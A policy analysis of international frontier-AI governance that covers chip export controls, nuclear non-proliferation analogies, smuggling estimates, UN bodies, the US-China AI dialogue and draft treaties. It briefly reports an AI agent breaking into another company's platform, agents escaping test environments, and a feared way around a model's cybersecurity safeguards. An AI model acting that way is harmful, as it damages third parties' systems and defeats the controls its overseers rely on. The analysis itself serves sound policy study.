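While chips are scarce, refusing to sell them is a credible penalty in Barrett's sense, because suppliers can sell the same chips to someone else. If supply overtook demand, each refusal would mean a lost sale, and companies would put more pressure on their governments to allow the sale.

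### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' club

Nuclear technology is governed by both a global treaty and a smaller group of supplier states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits all parties to help with it and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

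The parties without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. Each state declares its material, and inspectors check the records against what is in its plants. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Parties may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. But the treaty does not list the equipment, and it does not bind states that have not joined.

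In 1974 India, which had never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year. They included the Soviet Union and France, although France did not join the NPT until 1992. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. Members agree on the guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws, without a treaty.

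The NPT gave non-proliferation wide legal support and a system of inspections. The suppliers added a detailed list of goods, which they could revise without ratification, and they could include a major exporter outside the treaty. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, they added items with both civilian and nuclear uses, and they made most nuclear exports conditional on safeguards over all the buyer's nuclear activities.

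Many developing countries resented the group because they had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for access to civilian technology, and a group they had not been invited to join was now setting extra conditions. In 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the group exempted India from its main safeguards condition even though India had still not joined the NPT, so states that had joined had reason to question what they had gained.

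The United States caused similar resentment over chips in January 2025, when it announced a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners would have had largely unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, while most other countries, including Poland and some other EU members, would have faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. Hatz notes that critics make the same complaint about proposals for a club of technologically advanced states, saying it could deepen global inequality.

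### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks down

The analogy between advanced chips and plutonium is strongest for production. Both come from a few large plants, inspectors can count both, and a state that wants either one usually has to buy equipment or materials from abroad.

The comparison between AI chips and fissile material is much weaker after production. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but anyone with a trained model can copy it without using the chips that trained it. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls as methods improve, whereas physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms, fairly stable.

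Chips also have far more legitimate uses than weapons-grade material. A hospital may use the same kind of chip as a frontier developer, so suppliers cannot treat every buyer as suspicious. Hatz's review adds that private companies do much more of the development in AI, and that governments disagree more about the risks.

The politics may be the hardest part to copy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and others, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They doubt the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

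The American export controls are meant to protect national security, and they contain no provision for lifting the restrictions if China regulates its frontier developers. China therefore has little reason to see a chip agreement among its suppliers as a first step towards an NPT for AI. A supplier group could offer to lift restrictions in return for such regulation, but its members would then have to be willing to sell chips to China.

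### What the chip controls have done

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and technology to particular Chinese companies, including Huawei, from 2019. In October 2022 it extended the controls to advanced AI chips, and tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

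Those controls have probably kept China's computing power well below what its companies would otherwise have bought. But Epoch estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this estimate in two ways. The first started with alleged diversions in court documents and news reports, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The second estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively, which is some reason to trust the rough size of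 the result. However, the methods are not fully independent, because some chips may appear in both sets of reports.

Third countries are important to the smuggling. *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A group of supplier states would need help from these third countries, which may want something in return. Chinese law does not prohibit selling the chips inside China. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips in foreign data centres without breaking the American controls, if they meet some restrictions on use and are not under sanctions.

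Smugglers also move parts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, described a scheme in which sellers attached Samsung memory to a cheap processor with weak solder, so that the buyer in China could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. WireScreen cites the finding in a briefing on chip supply chains. Controls on finished chips would miss such a shipment unless inspectors knew the product's real purpose.

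#### Chinese substitutes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and expects Nvidia's output to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch's range.

Memory is the main constraint on China's chip production for now. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so China was less independent of foreign suppliers than it appeared. Chinese foundries also lack the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch does not expect China to build its own before 2030.

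These figures suggest that the controls can keep China behind the United States, but a treaty might also need to keep developers below a fixed limit, which is much harder. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40 per cent of its maximum, then about 29,000 of them can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the same efficiency, it could finish the run in about 36 days, although Huawei's chips and software would probably be less efficient. Developers have already begun to use Chinese-made chips for training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

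#### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case in January 2026.

Supporters of sales argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give them less reason to buy from Huawei. Opponents point to the quantities involved. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Those chips, each about as fast as an H100 but with more memory, would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output this year.

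The actual numbers seem to have been much smaller. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, counted 250,000 H200s made for China, but not how many were delivered. It reported that Nvidia had then moved some production capacity to newer chips for American customers. It argues that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 sold to China, because the same capacity could have produced a better chip.

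China may also refuse to buy. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of it. A promise of chips is therefore less useful for bringing China into an agreement than it would be for a country with no chip industry. China can also withhold scarce inputs of its own. In October 2025 it announced wider controls on rare earth metals, some of which are needed for chipmaking equipment, and suspended them weeks later as part of a trade deal with the United States.

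### When a supplier cuts off the model itself

A supplier state can also restrict access to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company then cut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the order as a use of national security export controls.

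According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

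The suspension was brief, but it showed how quickly a host state can act against a model whose weights the developer has not published. No treaty body could have met that fast, and the order stopped a service that foreign regulators could only have blocked country by country. It also cut off both allies and rivals, and allied governments had no say. For a country that depends on American models, an agreement might be worth joining just to get advance notice and some limits on when the United States can do this.

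### As capability gets cheaper

Chip controls and training-compute thresholds both assume that a dangerous capability needs a lot of computing power. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which means dividing by nearly three each year. The table starts with a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP and divides that requirement by three each year, with the same assumptions about chips as before.

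| Years later | Training compute needed | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering the capability almost immediately, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would stop covering it soon after the second year. By the third year, a buyer would need about 1,100 chips to reach it. According to Epoch's study of smuggling, a Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 about a single order for 2,000 chips.

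The treaty could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to cover many more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. After three years, inspectors would be looking for clusters of about 1,000 chips, which are much easier to hide than clusters of 29,000.

Growth in chip production adds to the problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute needed for a capability also falls threefold each year, the share of new chips needed for it falls 7.5-fold in one year and more than 400-fold in three. A control that let through the same small fraction of chips each year would eventually let through enough to develop that capability.

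But the leading developers can use the better methods too and have more chips to use them on, so they should usually keep their lead. The threefold rate is a past average, and the cost of particular capabilities may fall faster or slower. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across many scattered data centres, would make his proposals much less attractive.

Secrecy would probably gain little more time. Hatz describes Toby Ord's research on the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies learned important secrets despite strict security. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader's security were that strict.

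#### Open weights and distillation

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities without further training. Users still need chips to run the model, but often very few. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matches the much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. At two bytes per parameter, OLMo's weights take up 64 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one H100. These results don't establish that the two models are equally capable overall, but they do show that a supplier cannot judge what a model can do from the number of chips its user has.

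Capability also spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to produce answers similar to a stronger model's. This takes much less computing power than developing the skill from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, prepared mostly with its stronger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for the same base model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

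Developers can try to stop others from distilling their models by watching for suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. But a distiller's question can look much like a customer's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Chip controls could not have stopped this, because the models ran on Anthropic's own suppliers' chips.

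A developer that distills a stronger model has to wait for that model to exist, and the copy usually learns the tasks in its training examples better than the original's other abilities. A company also needs a great many chips after training to serve millions of customers or run thousands of agents. By restricting chip sales, supplier states can therefore slow a rival's progress at the frontier and limit the scale at which it uses AI for much longer than they can keep a particular capability to themselves.

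Controlling chips and other scarce inputs may not be enough when a model has a capability that is dangerous even on one machine, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Only the developer or its home state can prevent the release of that model's weights, and several leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese. Supplier states that wanted to prevent these releases would therefore also need China's agreement.

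## Talks among all states and talks between the United States and China

China could agree to limits on frontier AI at the United Nations, where it is one of 193 members, or in direct talks with the United States. Governments tried both in 2026, but by early December neither had produced a binding rule on frontier models.

| Talks | Who takes part | How they decide | Result so far | Legal force |
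|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | 40 experts; all UN members | Experts write a report and states discuss it | A mandate for yearly reports and meetings | None on states' AI policy |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to a weapons convention | Consensus | A plan to work on an accord by 2028 | No new limits |
| US-China dialogue on AI | Two governments | Both must agree | More talks and a channel for incidents | Two separate statements, no treaty |
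| Shenzhen understanding | Two presidents | Both must agree | Humans stay involved in military decisions | Reported orally by one side |

### A panel and a dialogue at the UN

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their task is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the report and compare their own approaches. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It also limited both bodies to civilian AI.

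Neither body can give a state new duties. The Assembly's own resolutions are only recommendations, apart from decisions on internal matters such as the UN budget. The July meeting therefore created no new legal obligation for the United States to supervise OpenAI's tests.

Scientific advice has led to a treaty before. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and states adopted the climate convention in 1992. Governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line, but the AI experts write theirs alone. Writing alone should be faster, though a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say that it never agreed to it.

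The AI panel also depends on existing research. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand access to a model, so it will know little about unreleased models beyond what their developers choose to disclose.

### States outside the smaller groups

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 countries have no say in which dangers developers test for or which languages they test in, even if their hospitals and banks use the developers' models.

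A World Internet Conference report led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge makes a similar case for a system centred on the UN. It argues that no country can escape AI's cross-border effects or control them alone. It adds that countries differ widely in their AI industries and their capacity to regulate, so a system that includes only the advanced states would overlook what the others need.

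Taking part in international talks does not guarantee protection. Australia helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention and endorsed the Bletchley declaration, yet it learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox. Australia would have needed the United States to accept a duty to warn it, which the UN's new bodies do not impose. UN membership also does not cover every important place, since Taiwan has no seat.

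China presents itself as the defender of universal membership. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and China published an action plan on global AI governance. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times. The partnerships suggest that these countries' governments are interested in China's offer of cooperation, but do not commit them to China's view of how the UN should govern AI.

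The proposals also serve China's interests. Developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's wish for easier access to advanced technology. The World Internet Conference's report criticises export controls alongside its calls for cooperation on safety. American officials are therefore likely to see a UN-centred system partly as a way to press the United States to loosen its chip controls.

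China is using talks with the United States as well as the UN. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a shift towards the American approach, and whether it was a sufficient framework for governing AI. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel. He also called the dialogue an important pathway, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither article reports him saying whether the dialogue was sufficient.

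Some smaller states with valuable technology are trying to secure a role in the talks. In late November the foreign ministers of China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting both a UN role in governing military AI and further talks on export controls. Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a report from Hong Kong, quotes a Beijing economist who says that European countries do not want to be left out of the discussion. The Netherlands has more bargaining power than most because it is home to ASML.

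### Why the United States objects to global regulation

According to VOA, Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, accepts diplomacy on AI but says dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios has also rejected a "globalist scheme of control", and the United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI either (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

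The United States also disputes the UN's authority over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States could have blocked the appointments under a consensus rule, but the Assembly decides by vote.

The American objection has some force against a body that could limit companies by majority vote, because most of the countries voting would have no frontier developer and would lose little from the limits. The objection is weaker against a panel that can only publish a report. Still, Kratsios's worry about drift toward further agreements has some basis, because the first climate report led to negotiations within months and framework conventions are meant to make further agreements easier.

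American policy on this has changed. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July, China sponsored one on helping other countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus. Neither resolution was binding, which made agreement much easier.

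Each government has also suspected that calls for restraint would help the other. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media treated the same warnings as an attempt to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to talk later that month.

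### What the consensus rule did to the talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, its parties have also discussed autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a human decision. These talks are relevant to frontier AI because they show how the consensus rule works when the United States and other major powers object. However, they cover weapons rather than frontier models, and a drone can identify a tank using a program far too small to reach any compute threshold.

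Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines that operate without human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules soon, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, according to Mother Jones.

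On 21 November the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while campaigners said it only postponed the problem by two more years.

If the parties had voted instead, and all of the nearly 100 supporters had been entitled to vote, they would have met a two-thirds threshold (86 of 128) and perhaps a three-quarters threshold (96).

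The result would be different under the ozone treaty's original voting rule, which required the majority to also represent at least half of the parties' consumption. For weapons, the closest equivalent to consumption might be arms exports. The United States, Russia and Israel accounted for about 54 per cent of the world's exports of major arms from 2020 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so together they could have blocked binding rules if votes were weighted by exports. A rule for frontier AI weighted by computing power would give the United States a similar veto.

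The Arms Trade Treaty shows that changing the voting rule can get a treaty adopted but cannot make every major power join it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The treaty entered into force the following year. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. China abstained in the 2013 vote and joined the treaty in 2020.

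The vote produced a treaty that a consensus requirement would have prevented. One reluctant power later joined, but the others did not. A General Assembly majority could adopt an AI treaty in the same way, but if the United States stayed out of a treaty on frontier training, most of the world's AI computing power would be outside the treaty's limits. The loss would be smaller for a treaty that mainly requires states to share information, though other states would still want American incident reports most.

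### The dialogue and the incident channel

The talks between the United States and China began with Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the session.

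Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

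"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese account kept the usual term. The difference may never matter, since both governments mean the same technology. But most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the term could cause trouble if officials had to decide whether a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was an "SI incident".

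Neither account defines an incident, which is the larger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

Under that narrower test, an American agent that broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid would clearly count. The United States would have a strong reason to call at once, so that China did not mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might not count, because an American company's agents had attacked another company's platform, but Chinese developers could have learned from it how test environments fail. An emergency channel would be useful even if it carried only warnings about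 incidents like the first, but it would do little to prevent future accidents.

A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. Such talks would help officials learn who to call and how the other side describes a technical failure.

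Regular talks between the two governments are easily interrupted. China suspended talks with the United States on climate and military matters in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it too. But both governments badly want a working trade relationship, which may keep the dialogue going when interest in AI safety alone would not.

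Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would protect both countries against shared risks and prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the same remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

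The United States and China could reduce risk by exchanging test methods, without either country giving up a model. But the exchange could also teach a rival how to find a dangerous capability. The two governments could start by sharing general lessons, such as how to isolate an AI agent during a test, and keep their detailed tests for weapons-related capabilities private.

### The Shenzhen meeting

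Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second and last day of the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Relations over chips were tense. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls and restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, which they had generally been able to rent until then. A week before the meeting, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused the United States of promoting AI cooperation while limiting technology exports to China.

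The day after the meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another.

The choice between those phrases would decide what armed forces could do. Some warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a person would be too slow. A rule that people must take part in any military decision might forbid this automatic mode, depending on whether switching the gun on counts as taking part. A rule about major actions would allow it and would mainly prevent an AI system from starting an attack by itself.

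No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. An oral promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland. But both sides in that case agreed on what the minister had said. Bessent's brief and inconsistent account would be much weaker evidence of a legal duty.

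In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The later Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but nobody outside the two governments can say which ones.

Trump spoke more warmly of regulation after Shenzhen. He announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports these remarks and Bessent's insistence that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Trump's position is consistent with his rejection of global rules if he objects mainly to an institution that could outvote the United States, because he can refuse any proposal in a negotiation with Xi.

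The two governments planned to continue the talks on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither seems to have published an account of that session by 4 December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would apply to the companies, unlike the dialogue and channel.

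On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Beijing has also proposed restricting exports of Chinese AI tools capable of hacking and trained with sensitive data. If those restrictions covered downloads, they could keep some Chinese developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. China would then be limiting such releases for its own reasons, without an American concession.

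### Whether the two powers should agree first

A bilateral agreement is attractive because the United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's newer estimate. If they limited frontier development, other states would benefit even without joining, as the eight smaller states did in the earlier example based on Barrett's model.

The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a good precedent. After wider talks had dragged on for years, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a text in Moscow in less than two weeks that July. They opened it to every state in August, and it entered into force in October. More than 100 states signed it. Radioactive fallout then declined worldwide, including in countries that had not taken part in the negotiations.

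However, the same treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the three powers continued their own tests underground. China and France, which were still developing their arsenals, refused to join. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. An AI agreement that let the leading states keep their most capable systems for internal use but forbade others to build similar ones could provoke the same response from the next country able to train a frontier model.

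Other states can accept a text more readily if they have a chance to change it. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967. Over the following months, states without nuclear weapons obtained stronger provisions on disarmament and civilian technology. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, less than a year after the joint drafts, although the three powers' test ban had taken less time. The United States and China could agree on a draft and then let other states negotiate over it, if they were prepared to make concessions.

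The 2026 talks have not yet reached the point where this choice arises. In May, Washington and Beijing promised to talk, and in September they moved to a dialogue and a channel. That is fast compared with the weapons talks, because the process has so far required little of either side. The two governments have not announced any limit on frontier models that other countries could join.

Other countries are most exposed when the United States and China owe duties only to each other. Restraint by the two powers could protect Kenya from a dangerous model even if Kenya signed nothing. But if an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's computers, the US-China channel would give Kenya no more right to a warning than Australia had after the Medicare breach. The UN panel's next yearly report would come too late to help.

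There is a precedent for starting with all states when negotiating incident warnings. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected radiation. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October. Under the convention, which the United States and China have both joined, a party must promptly notify, directly or through the agency, the states that an accident may affect.

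States could agree so quickly because the duty was light and any of them might need a warning. The same is true of AI incidents. The United States has already promised China a channel, and extending it to other governments would not give any government a vote on how American companies build models.

An AI version would need some changes. Unlike radiation, which spreads to neighbouring countries, an agent can enter a computer anywhere, so the home state might first have to work out which countries to notify. Hackers could also learn of a weakness from a public warning before anyone had repaired it, so the home state would need a way to contact the affected government privately.

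## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI's capabilities. Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit them.

The two strictest proposals aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same wording but puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge.

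The other two proposals would let companies keep developing frontier models under supervision. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, it would require audits of models, security and company practices. Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of large training runs, an International AI Agency to check that regulation, the Secure Chips Agreement, and a joint project by the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models.

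| | Book's draft | Coalition draft | Conditional treaty | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they limit | Training, chip clusters and research | The same | Training above a compute threshold | Frontier training, access to chips and, later, release |
| Main threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | The same | Audits above the threshold | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time |
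| What stops a run | Crossing the cap, or worrying behaviour in a smaller run | The same, or refusal by an American or Chinese inspector | A finding of unacceptable risk | A regulator's doubts about safety, or a breach of the rules |
| Who checks | A new international agency | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | A network of AI safety institutes | National regulators, monitored by an international agency |

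### Which states come first

Neither the book's draft nor the coalition draft has an article on entry into force, so by default one reluctant negotiating government could hold up the treaty. Negotiators would probably add one, and in the coalition draft that article would have to name the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to start and nearly every other state to follow, either in return for security and access to AI infrastructure or under threat of sanctions. Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

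Belfield would start with allies. The International AI Agency could grow out of cooperation among their AI safety institutes, and agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase of the joint project. This approach would be easier to begin, but China might see an American-led project as a reason to speed up its own work, which would make a later agreement harder.

### What the limits would stop

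DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company that repeated that run would exceed the 10²⁴ cap in both full drafts. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with 10²⁴ FLOP by the time a treaty takes effect. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed have thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that the thresholds depend more on how cautious the drafters are than on any measurement of danger.

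The thresholds would also move in different directions. Belfield's threshold is meant to rise so that it covers only a few of the largest runs. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier would no longer be supervised. The cap in the full drafts would probably have to fall as methods improved.

To slow that process, both full drafts also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result about sevenfold. Their agreement would require governments to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The book's draft restricts any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models, while the coalition draft restricts only research that would materially advance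 AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The coalition's narrower rule would leave scientists more freedom, but officials would have to judge where untested ideas might lead.

Both drafts allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

### When the evidence is unclear

The conditional treaty would stop development only when the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. It would restrict development less than a ban if most models proved safe. But it depends heavily on tests that cannot yet certify a model as safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute has said of its own evaluations.

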